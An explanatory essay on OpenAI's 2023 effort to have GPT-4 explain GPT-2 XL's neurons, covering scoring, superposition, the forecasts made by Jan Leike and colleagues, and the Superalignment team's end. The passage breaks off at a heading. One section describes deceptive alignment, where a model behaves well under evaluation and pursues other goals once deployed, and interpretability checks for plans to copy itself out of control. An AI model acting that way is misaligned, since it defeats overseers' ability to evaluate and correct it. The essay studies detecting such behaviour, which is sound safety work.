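# The 2023 forecast that language models would automatically explain every neuron

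## What does it mean to explain a neuron?

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of a neural network do. The best-known early attempt is *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 9, 2023), which used GPT-4 to write and score a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model that OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. It expected better models to write better explanations, and it hoped eventually to interpret its largest models this way to find safety problems before and after deployment.

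Judging that forecast takes some idea of what a neuron is, and of what would count as explaining one.

### Tokens, layers, neurons

A language model works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To compute these probabilities, the model represents each token in the sequence as a list of numbers (a vector) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024) describes GPT-2 XL as having 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Its vectors are 1,600 numbers long. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The neurons are in the feed-forward part. Each layer has 6,400 of them,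 so the model has 48 × 6,400 = 307,200 neurons in total.

Each neuron does a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies the 1,600 numbers in the vector by 1,600 weights of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed curve. The result is the neuron's activation on that token, a single number. For one neuron, the formula in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) comes down to

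a = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the vector, w the neuron's input weights, b the constant and σ the curve. GPT-2 uses a curve with the name GeLU, σ(z) = zΦ(z), in which Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sum of 3 comes out as about 2.996 and a sum of −3 as about −0.004, so strongly negative sums all but vanish. The layer then multiplies a second set of 1,600 weights by the activation and adds the product to the vector for later layers to use. When the activation is high, researchers say that the neuron fires.

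All of these weights are public, but they don't come with a description of what in the text makes this particular sum large.

### Reading a neuron by hand

The usual way to explain a neuron is to run the model over a large body of text, record the neuron's activation on every token, and collect the passages where its activation is highest. A person reads these passages, guesses what they have in common, and tests the guess on new text.

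Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied a model with 16 layers and 65,536 neurons. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all, and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing then described any pattern that recurred in at least three of the 25 and marked it as shallow (a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (a shared topic). They found at least one pattern for every sampled neuron. One neuron in the first layer fired on texts ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer fired on passages about television shows that had little wording in common. The patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the retrieved texts.

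The annotations suggested that lower layers respond to surface wording and upper layers to topics. To test this, the team took 1,600 neurons, deleted the first, the last or a random token from the 50 texts that most activated each neuron, and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones, as expected if upper-layer neurons depend less on the final word.

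Even so, the annotators saw only the examples that activated each neuron most strongly, and one person judged each neuron. Such examples can mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports a neuron whose top sentences looked like song titles in one dataset and had nothing to do with song titles in another. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Batson and colleagues argue that researchers should treat any such description as a hypothesis until it has predicted something, and that the field has often skipped that step.

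Explaining every neuron by hand would also take a lot of labour. Geva and colleagues read about one neuron in 410. At an assumed ten minutes per neuron, which is probably too little time if it must include a test, a trained person would need 51,200 hours, or roughly 25 years of full-time work, to cover GPT-2 XL. A hundred readers could finish in three months, so the job is conceivable for a model of this size. But OpenAI had in mind networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and a model with ten times as many neurons would take one reader 250 years at the same pace.

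Studying neurons more closely doesn't necessarily explain more of them. *Darkness Visible* (2026) analyzes the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a smaller version of the same model, and gives a readable account of 27 neurons. It concludes that the other 3,040 or so "remain opaque".

### Neurons that respond to several things

Many neurons lack a single clear meaning, so speed isn't the only obstacle to explaining them. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known image model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that neurons that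 correspond cleanly to one concept seem to be rare in large language models.

Geva and colleagues' annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. This supports the same conclusion only weakly, because some of those patterns overlap. For example, one neuron fired on military texts that also ended in "base" or "bases".

The leading explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model has more concepts to track than neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and every neuron takes part in many patterns. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with two neurons that have to represent three concepts: red, green and blue. Red is the pair of activations (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these pairs point to the corners of an equilateral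 triangle, which is as far apart as three arrows can get. When several colours are present, the neurons' activations are the sum of those colours' pairs.

A later layer can recover the colours. To find how much red is present, it multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in red's pair, adds the products, and sets any negative result to zero. It does the same for green and blue.

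| Colours present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Red recovered | Green recovered | Blue recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one colour, the recovery is perfect. With two, the right colours come back at half strength. With all three, the activations cancel, as if there were no colour at all. Different shades can also produce the same two activations, as do a dark red at one third of full strength and a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. This ambiguity disappears if at most two colours ever occur together, so the scheme works only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at any one time.

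Now consider someone who reads neuron 1 by its top examples. They would see pure red and write "red". That isn't wrong, but the neuron's activation also shifts whenever green or blue appears, and the label gives no hint of it. (The toy neurons can go well below zero, which GPT-2's cannot, but the mixing doesn't depend on that.)

Real layers have far more than two dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions, which barely interfere with one another, grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that when the directions are spread as evenly as possible, a layer can always tell which concepts are present, as long as the number present at once stays below a limit on the order of the square root of the number of neurons (80 for 6,400 neurons).

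Elhage and colleagues tested whether trained networks do this by training very small ones to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the concepts were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. These results establish superposition in toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how much carries over to real ones. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

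The 2023 forecast is harder to fulfil if a neuron takes part in dozens of unrelated patterns, because no short sentence would describe it well and a better explanation writer could help only to a limited extent. Part of the problem would be choosing the neuron as the thing to explain, which is why researchers later turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that try to separate the mixed concepts.

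### Trigger, effect and mechanism

"This neuron fires on full stops" describes what triggers a neuron but leaves out its effect on the rest of the model. OpenAI used nearly this example to make the same point. Such a neuron might be signalling that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences.

Finding a neuron's effect takes other methods. One is ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation with zero, or with its average, and seeing what changes in the model's output. Another is to work out from the neuron's output weights which next tokens it favours. Geva and colleagues did this for their whole model and checked how often the token a neuron favoured most was the one that came next in its top text. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate climbed to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. So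 trigger and effect are clearly related in the upper layers, but you can seldom infer the effect from the trigger. There are exceptions, such as a neuron in layer 15 that favours the word "part", which came next in 92% of its top 50 texts (as in "in large part"). The near-zero rate in the lower layers may be partly due to the method, since those layers may encode information in a form that this conversion to words can't decode.

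Explaining the mechanism is a further step, which requires showing how the network's weights turn the input into the activation and how neurons combine to perform a task. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studies how the small version of GPT-2 completes a span of years, where the end year has to be later than the start year. The researchers took one layer of 3,072 neurons and replaced each neuron's direct contribution to the output, one neuron at a time. Most replacements made almost no difference. Each neuron that did matter contributed part of the comparison, and even the ten most important together only partly reproduced what the layer did. The same was true of other layers. A perfect description of any one of these neurons would not have revealed how GPT-2 compares two numbers.

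The explanations that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 describe only what makes a neuron fire. OpenAI listed this among the method's limits and added that, as a result, the explanations capture correlations, and even one with a high score could fail badly on text unlike the text it was based on. This seriously limits their use in safety work, because a developer looking for deception wants to know what a part of the model does, including in situations that may not have come up before.

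### Automatic labels before 2023

Automated tools were labelling neurons well before GPT-4, mostly in image models. The early tools chose labels from a fixed list. NetDissect, for instance, compared the image regions that activate a neuron with regions already marked as "grass" or "car" and chose the best match, so it could only report concepts on the list.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a method that writes free text instead. It represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. It searches for a description that people would be likely to give to those regions but unlikely to give to neurons in general, which discourages vague answers. MILAN estimates both likelihoods with models trained on human descriptions. The researchers paid people to write 60,000 of these, covering about 20,000 neurons in seven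 vision models. On four networks held out of the training data, MILAN's descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 for similarity in meaning to human descriptions, using a standard measure, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for NetDissect.

MILAN described what activates a neuron, as GPT-4 would a year later, and it also had trouble with neurons that respond to unrelated things. Its description of a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

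## What exactly was forecast in 2023, and by whom?

OpenAI set no date and no target score for explaining every neuron in a language model. Its May 2023 announcement presented a method and some results, and only a few sentences were about the future, most of them worded as hopes. OpenAI's expectations have to be pieced together from those sentences and two long interviews that Jan Leike gave that summer. Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and one of the neuron paper's ten authors. Bills and colleagues credit Nick Cammarata with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons and name Jeff Wu and William Saunders as the project's leaders. Wu and Saunders signed the announcement along with Leike, so it expresses their hopes as much as his.

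Between them, the announcement and the interviews contain four claims that later evidence can support or undermine:

1. Researchers can run the method over every unit of the largest models.
2. Explanations get better as the models that write them get better.
3. The method will extend from single neurons to circuits, which are groups of units that carry out a task together.
4. The explanations will help to detect dishonesty and other safety problems, before and after deployment.

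### Running the method on the largest models

OpenAI wrote that it "eventually" wanted to interpret its largest models, which is a goal rather than a prediction. Leike explained the reasoning to Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that someone checking a model for deception must not miss details, but can't know in advance where in the network to look. Researchers who study neurons by hand see the details but cover only part of the network. An automated method might provide both detail and coverage, and once OpenAI had one that ran over a whole network, it "could just spend a lot of compute and run it on the biggest model".

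Leike didn't think the 2023 method was ready for this. He told Wiblin that OpenAI could in theory run it on GPT-4, but that doing so would be very expensive and the explanations weren't yet good enough to justify the cost. OpenAI had also found that the method did worse when GPT-4 was explaining neurons in larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

Read literally, the claim only requires running the method over every unit. A catalogue like the one for GPT-2 XL, made for a much larger model, would satisfy it even if most of the entries were useless. Leike hoped for a technique that covered the whole model and also worked really well, which he said would be "a complete game changer". Wiblin suggested that such a technique might list the hundred or so concepts that were active while the model produced an answer, and Leike agreed.

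### Better models, better explanations

OpenAI stated only this one of the four claims as a flat prediction. It wrote that as future models become more intelligent and more helpful as assistants, "we will find better explanations". It presented this as a main attraction of the approach, because the explanations would keep pace with AI development without requiring new ideas.

OpenAI had some evidence for this. More capable explainer models scored higher on average, and GPT-4 still did worse than human explainers, which suggested room for improvement. Scores also rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples to its own explanation and revised it, and when OpenAI trained subject models with a different activation function (the fixed function that turns a neuron's combined input into its output). Leike thought the automatic score mattered as much as the explanations, because anyone who can measure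 quality with little effort can start to optimise it. He added that a more capable model could improve the scoring too.

However, the average could rise without every neuron getting a good explanation. OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons may be impossible to describe in a short text, because they are polysemantic or because they respond to a single concept that people have no word for. OpenAI also didn't say how much the explanations would improve, so even a small gain would technically make the prediction true.

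The forecast is also somewhat ambiguous about what would improve. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of AXRP, a podcast on research into extreme risks from AI, Leike described the score as an imperfect proxy for whether a person would think the explanation is good. Higher scores would confirm the prediction by OpenAI's measure, but an explanation that a person thinks is good can still be wrong.

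### From neurons to circuits

OpenAI wrote that it wanted "eventually" to automatically find and explain entire circuits, in which neurons and attention heads (the units of a layer's attention part) work together. It also wanted models that could form, test and revise any hypothesis about a network, as a human researcher does. These were also stated as goals, and the 2023 method could do neither.

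In the interviews, Leike went further and questioned whether neurons were worth explaining one by one. He told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that a neuron is "not quite the right thing to interpret", because models mix concepts across neurons. He had said much the same to Wiblin. Filan asked how much of the remaining work was finding a better unit to interpret and how much was scaling up. Leike answered that both were necessary and that finding the unit could well be much harder.

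Within about three months of the paper, Leike, its best-known advocate, was describing the neuron explanations as a simple example of what automation could do. He did not defend the idea that researchers would learn how a model works by labelling each of its neurons. A critic who shows that neurons are bad units of analysis is therefore agreeing with Leike, but may still have a valid objection to the announcement, which proposed starting with neurons and attention heads.

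Leike also wanted evidence about causes. One of the better explanations from 2023 was for a neuron that fired on text related to Canada, but he said this was only a correlation so far. To test it, a researcher should write new text about Canada and check that the neuron fires, write text about similar subjects and check that it doesn't, and remove the Canadian references from a passage to see whether it stops firing. These tests would still only cover what triggers the neuron, and an account of a circuit also has to include what the neuron does.

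### Finding dishonesty

OpenAI hedged its safety claim more heavily than the others. Right after making it, the company said it had "a long way to go" before these techniques could reveal behaviour like dishonesty.

The paper's main concern was deceptive alignment. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* quotes the paper's definition, in which a model behaves well while people evaluate it but would pursue different goals once deployed. Behavioural tests have trouble catching such a model because it behaves well when tested, so researchers would like to look inside it.

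In July 2023 OpenAI made this part of a larger plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that would build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and use it to work out how to align systems much smarter than people. Automated interpretability appeared in the plan as a way to search for "problematic internals" in that researcher. Leike explained to Wiblin how the check would work:

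- Developers align the model by some other method.
- They then use interpretability tools to look for signs of deception, or of plans to copy itself out of the company's control.
- If they find such signs, they should not simply train the model until the signs go away, because that would probably make the tools useless.
- If they find nothing, this is some evidence that the model is safe, provided that they know the tools would have found a problem.

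That proviso is a demanding one. It requires tools with a known rate of misses, and the 2023 method was nowhere near having one.

Leike called interpretability "neither necessary, nor sufficient" for alignment. He thought developers might succeed by studying behaviour alone, and he had no good story of how a complete understanding of a model's internals would solve the problem. He told Filan he would be impressed if researchers used interpretability to discover something nobody knew about a reward model roughly the size of GPT-4. Reward models supply the training signal when developers train a chatbot on human preferences. Ideally, the researchers would find that the model was rewarding behaviour its developers didn't want. This was the closest OpenAI or Leike came to giving a concrete test of the safety claim. Leike thought it was doable, but as of that summer he knew of no interpretability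 result on language models that he would call a slam dunk.

### The 2027 deadline and the team behind it

In 2023, OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and Leike gave the deadline as "by mid-2027". Neuron explanations were part of that effort but had no deadline of their own.

Leike told Filan that after two years the team would want a good sense of which techniques could align an automated researcher, and that after three it would want to be mostly done building one. He said the project would take longer if AI progress was too slow to produce a capable enough model. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success wasn't guaranteed. When Filan asked what would happen if interpretability or another part of the plan proved harder than expected, Leike said the team would have to tell the public it had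 missed its goal.

The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 its other leader, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, left the company, and Leike resigned two days later. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the company then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. But OpenAI described the change as integrating the work more deeply with its other research teams, which it said had begun weeks earlier (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). By August, according to Fortune (2024), Wu and Bills had also left OpenAI, bringing the departures to at least four of the neuron paper's ten authors.

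Leike's case for covering whole models relied on having a lot of computing power, and there was a dispute over how much his team received. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to that, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. One of them said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn, but Leike wrote publicly when he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but didn't single out interpretability.

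The people who had made the forecast were no longer together to carry it out, and it isn't obvious who would now make the public report that Leike promised. None of this is evidence that the four claims are false, because a company can drop a research programme for reasons unrelated to whether it would have worked, and other groups were free to continue.

### A bolder forecast about GPT-6

A commenter outside OpenAI made a more precise forecast. In *New OpenAI Paper*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, they predicted that GPT-6 would "probably be able to analyze all the neurons in itself with >0.5 scores". They thought this would be close to the point where AI systems can improve themselves, and hoped that researchers would by then mostly understand GPT-2 through GPT-5.

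Unlike anything in OpenAI's announcement, this forecast specifies a model, a threshold and a share of the neurons. The threshold is modest because the score is mainly a correlation between simulated and real activations, and with a correlation of 0.5, a straight-line fit to the simulated activations accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the real ones. The word "all" makes the forecast bold, since a single neuron that nobody can explain to that standard would refute it. Only OpenAI, or someone to whom it gave access, could test the forecast, because the method requires recording the model's activations.

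Another commenter replied that the forecast assumes the task is possible, "which is doubtful" given superposition and polysemantic neurons. This seems to me the stronger position if explanations have to be short. It is weaker against long explanations, which could list a neuron's unrelated patterns, and the original comment set no limit on length.

The forecast also included GPT-6 explaining itself. Wiblin asked Leike whether a model might be especially good at this. Leike doubted it and asked whether Wiblin could look at his own neurons and explain them. He conceded that a person might learn a lot by watching a perfect scan of their own brain while thinking, and pointed out that GPT-4, unlike a person, could have such a scanner.

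### Does the explainer have to be smarter than its subject?

The longest argument in the thread was about whether larger models need ever more capable explainers. It began with one commenter's plan for scaling up the work. Researchers would divide a network into pieces, such as neurons, analyse a few by hand and write down exactly what they did. GPT-4, given analysis tools and access to the network's weights, would then repeat the procedure on the rest. The commenter was sceptical of the plan but thought it worth trying, and named two ways it could fail. Each piece might need its own kind of analysis, leaving no general procedure for GPT-4 to follow. Or a few procedures might work on every piece, but applying them to the rest would add nothing useful to what researchers had learned from the first few.

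Someone else objected that interpreting a model requires a larger one, which doesn't look safe. The reply was that an explainer needs some minimum ability, but there is no obvious reason for this minimum to rise with the size of the model being explained. A larger network has more neurons, but each may be no harder to explain.

The objector's intuition was that a smarter mind uses more sophisticated algorithms, which take more intelligence to analyse. The objector gave the example of arguing with someone less practised in debate, who hears "if A then B" as "A and B" and never sees how the parts of the reasoning fit together. The other side answered that you can build up to the hard idea in steps. You first teach the person to treat "not A" as a simple statement, C, and then introduce "C or B", which is logically the same as "if A then B".

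The same commenter applied this to networks with a toy example in which every neuron performs an elementary operation on two neurons from the layer below. A neuron in layer 6 can then depend on 2⁶ = 64 inputs, and a neuron in layer 32 on 2³², or about 4.3 billion. But someone who already understands layer 31 can understand a neuron in layer 32 as one simple operation on two neurons they already know.

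I find this persuasive for the toy network but much less so for a real one. A neuron in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 inputs, not two. The argument also needs nearly perfect explanations at every step. If each layer's explanations preserved 90% of what mattered in the layer below, only about 3% would be left after 32 layers. Most importantly, the 2023 method gave GPT-4 only text and activations, with no explanations of earlier layers to build on. GPT-4 therefore had to explain each late-layer neuron from scratch, and in the toy example that is the case where difficulty grows with depth. OpenAI's suspicion that later layers are harder to explain is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. The argument for constant difficulty therefore supports a method that explains how neurons combine, which was still an aspiration in 2023.

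OpenAI's experiment used a stronger model to explain a weaker one, which, as The Decoder points out, is a problem if nobody knows whether the stronger model is trustworthy. Bills and colleagues hoped that smaller models, which people could trust, would either scale up to a "full interpretability audit" or teach researchers enough to design better audits. A full audit is possible only if a small model can explain a large one. If the explainer has to be as capable as its subject, developers would be relying on a model that itself needs an audit.

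## How did GPT-4 explain GPT-2's neurons, and how well did it do?

For each neuron in GPT-2 XL, OpenAI showed GPT-4 some passages of text with the neuron's activation on every token, and asked for a short description of what activates the neuron. A separate run of GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, without seeing the real ones. Explanations scored higher the more closely the predictions matched the real activations. The average score was roughly 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match and an irrelevant explanation gets about 0.

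Bills and colleagues call GPT-2 XL the subject model because it is the one under study. They call GPT-4 the explainer model when it writes the description and the simulator model when it makes the predictions.

### Writing an explanation

The team ran GPT-2 XL over a large sample of its training text, recorded every neuron's activation on every token, and picked out the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) say in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university class, that these excerpts led to better explanations than random ones.

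Sources differ on how many excerpts were used and how many GPT-4 saw. Atkinson and Feucht say there were 50,000 excerpts and GPT-4 saw the top 20 for each neuron. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, say there were 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each and GPT-4 saw the top five. Their figures are probably right, because they ran OpenAI's released code to compare other prompts with it. By their figures, GPT-4 based each explanation on 320 tokens out of 3.84 million, or one in 12,000.

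The prompt listed each token on its own line beside its activation, scaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. Negative activations became 0, and the neuron's highest recorded activation became 10. If fewer than a fifth of the tokens had values above zero, the prompt listed those with values above zero again separately to help GPT-4 focus on them.

The prompt first gave GPT-4 a few worked examples, which paired other neurons' activations with explanations that researchers had written. One used the passage "the sense of togetherness in our town is strong", with activations of 3 on "together", 7 on "ness" and 1 on "town". InfoQ's *OpenAI is Using GPT-4 to Explain Neurons' Behavior in GPT-2* quotes the explanation, which was that the main thing this neuron does is find "phrases related to community". That wording encourages GPT-4 to give a single theme, which suits a neuron that has one. For a polysemantic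 neuron, it pushes GPT-4 to either pick one of the patterns or find something vague enough to cover them all.

### Predicting activations from the explanation

The simulator received the explanation and a new passage, and had to predict a number from 0 to 10 for each token. The team didn't simply take the most likely number. It read off the probability that GPT-4 gave to each possible number and used these probabilities to compute an average. If GPT-4 gave a 10% chance to 0, a 70% chance to 1 and a 20% chance to 2, for example, the prediction would be 1.1. (InfoQ describes the numbers as the probability that the neuron activates, but they are predictions of how strongly it activates.)

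Predicting one token at a time took a full run of GPT-4 for each token, which was too slow for 307,200 neurons. The team instead wrote "unknown" beside every token in the passage. In the worked examples, the "unknown" entries switched to real numbers at a random point, so GPT-4 had to treat a number as possible anywhere in the list. Because a language model computes probabilities for what comes next at every position as it reads, a single run produced predictions for the whole passage.

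The scoring was hard for outsiders to reproduce because OpenAI's public interface didn't provide GPT-4's token probabilities. Lee and colleagues had to use a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator instead. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring neurons, used another older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, which its documentation called expensive.

The score also depends on how good the simulator is. *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to Explain AI"), a set of lecture slides from National Taiwan University, objects that a precise explanation will still score badly if the simulator is too weak to apply it.

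### Turning the predictions into a score

The main score is the correlation between the real and the simulated activations. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the real activations, s₁, s₂ and so on are the simulated ones, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

The top of the fraction is large when the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The bottom keeps the result between −1 and 1.

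Suppose a hypothetical neuron fires on two unrelated kinds of token, place names and brackets in computer code, but GPT-4's explanation mentions only the place names. The first passage below is from a travel article and the second is code. Each has six tokens.

| Passage | Activations | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel article | Real | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
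| Travel article | Simulated | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Code | Real | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Code | Simulated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the travel article alone, the real activations average 2.67 and the simulated ones 2. The top of the fraction is 60 and the bottom is √(93.3 × 48), or 66.9, so the score is about 0.90. With the code included, the top is 61 and the bottom is √(168.9 × 60), or 100.7, so the score falls to about 0.61. The explanation is as accurate about place names as before, but the score now includes activations that the explanation doesn't cover.

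The code passage would have no score by itself because its simulated activations never vary, which would make the correlation formula divide zero by zero. So the team calculated one correlation over the tokens of all the test passages together, rather than averaging a separate score for each passage.

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a simulator that predicts half the true activation everywhere still gets a perfect score. The square of the score is the share of the variation in the real activations that the simulation accounts for after rescaling. That share is 64% at a score of 0.8 and about 2% at 0.15.

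### Random passages and top passages

The choice of test passages matters a great deal. Random text shows how well the explanation describes the neuron's ordinary behaviour, but most neurons fire so rarely that a few random excerpts may contain no activations to predict. If a neuron fires on one token in a thousand, there is about a 73% chance that five random 64-token excerpts contain none (treating the tokens as independent).

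The team therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which mixes random excerpts with some of those that activate the neuron most. Each score in the published catalogue is based on ten excerpts, five of each kind, according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). Atkinson and Feucht write that the team used this mixture because a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, so it seemed worth testing how the method would perform if someone had already solved that problem.

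Top-and-random scoring can therefore give a high score to an incomplete explanation. Suppose the invented neuron fires slightly less strongly on brackets than on place names. All five of its top excerpts could then be about places, and five random excerpts would probably contain no code. The explanation would still score near 0.90, although it misses half of what the neuron does.

Explanations that are too broad also score higher than they should. Leo Gao, one of the paper's authors, was the first on the team to notice that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad, and he also discovered a "don't stop" neuron. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, illustrates the problem with a similar case, a unit that fires on "stop" only when it follows "don't" or "won't". The explanation "fires on 'stop'" correctly predicts every activation. It is wrong about "stop" in other contexts, but five random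 excerpts are unlikely to include such a case. The problem is how the excerpts are chosen, not the correlation formula. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) applied two basic checks to 18 ways of judging explanations. Correlation was one of the five that passed, while top-and-random sampling failed.

### Checking the score

A prediction that correlates with a neuron's activations could still miss whatever the rest of the model uses the neuron for. To check, the team ran a more expensive test in which it replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's output changed. Atkinson and Feucht call this the gold standard and give the formula for the resulting ablation score, which in simpler notation is

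ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(M_sim(x), M(x))] / E[JSD(M_mean(x), M(x))]

M(x) denotes the probabilities that the unmodified model gives to possible next tokens in passage x. M_sim(x) denotes them when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones, and M_mean(x) when the neuron's average activation replaces the real ones on every token. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The formula averages it over the tokens in a passage, and E is the average over passages.

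If fixing the neuron at its average shifts the output by 0.010 and using the simulation shifts it by 0.004, the ablation score is 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6. The score is 1 for a perfect simulation, 0 for one that shifts the output as much as the average does, and negative for one that shifts it more.

The simulator and GPT-2 use different scales, so the team first converted the simulated numbers using the straight line that best fit the real activations. In the travel article, the simulated 8 becomes about 10.2 and the simulated 2 becomes about 2.7.

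The team used correlation for the catalogue because it takes much less compute than ablation scoring and, on average, explanations with higher correlations also had higher ablation scores. But even explanations with a correlation of 0.9 averaged an ablation score of only 0.6 on top-and-random text and 0.3 on random text. A score of 0.3 means that substituting the simulator's predictions for the neuron's activations undid about 30% of the disruption caused by fixing the neuron at its average.

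The team also worried that, because GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator, an explanation could in principle score well through wording that helped the simulator but would mean nothing to a person. To test for this, the team showed contractors the same excerpts with the activations marked in colour and had them rate and rank five explanations for each neuron. The contractors tended to prefer the explanations that scored higher, which makes such wording unlikely, at least for GPT-4 in 2023.

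People can rate explanations much more highly than their correlations suggest, however. In the prompt study by Lee and colleagues, five co-authors rated GPT-4's explanations for neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's catalogue, without knowing which prompt had produced each explanation. Explanations from OpenAI's original prompt averaged 4.4 out of 5, while explanations from that prompt for neurons above the same cut-off had an average correlation of just 0.23. The raters compared the explanations with activations shown in OpenAI's neuron viewer, and it is easier to agree that a description fits visible examples than to predict activations from it.

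### The scores for GPT-2 XL

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, which is about 0.3% of the total. Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700 in the released data, or 0.6%. By OpenAI's reading, an explanation with that score captures most of what the neuron does on the text that activates it most, at least in GPT-4's judgement. That is a narrower claim than accounting for most of its behaviour. (When Huang and colleagues audited explanations from this top group, they found high error rates even there.)

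Most of the well-explained neurons were, in OpenAI's words, "not very interesting", and GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting ones well. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding, in a different model, that lower layers respond to surface wording, since a neuron's response to a particular word is easy to notice and simulate.

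*用 AI 來解釋 AI* gives an average score of 0.15 per neuron. The slides present one explanation that scored 0.42 as a success. In it, GPT-4 described a neuron as responding to "words and phrases related to performing actions correctly or properly". In a failure that scored 0.14, GPT-4's description was "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", while the human explanation was that the text just before contains a misspelling. In another failure, GPT-4 proposed "numbers, ordinal terms, and possessive constructions" for a neuron that fires when something breaks a pattern.

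Both failures probably have the same cause. These neurons respond to what came before a word, so the words they fire on have nothing in common. GPT-4 seems to have looked for a topic shared by the tokens with high activations. It didn't always make this mistake; according to the slides, it also recognised a neuron that fires when a sequence of similar words repeats or evolves.

Atkinson and Feucht describe the scores as quite low in general and even lower in later layers, though they describe top-and-random scores as more encouraging than random ones. In layer 10 out of 48, the average score was 0.147.

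The team compared GPT-4's explanations with a lookup table of each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary, which they used to predict activations on new text. In a second version, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from only the table's top entries. The table works well for a neuron that responds to particular words and badly for one that depends on context, because it predicts the same activation for "stop" wherever the word occurs. An explanation that does no better than the table is probably only equivalent to a list of words. Dan Mossing, another co-author, looked for neurons that GPT-4 explained better than the tokens alone did, and found several that were sensitive to context, including some that respond to similes.

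#### Human explanations and a rerun

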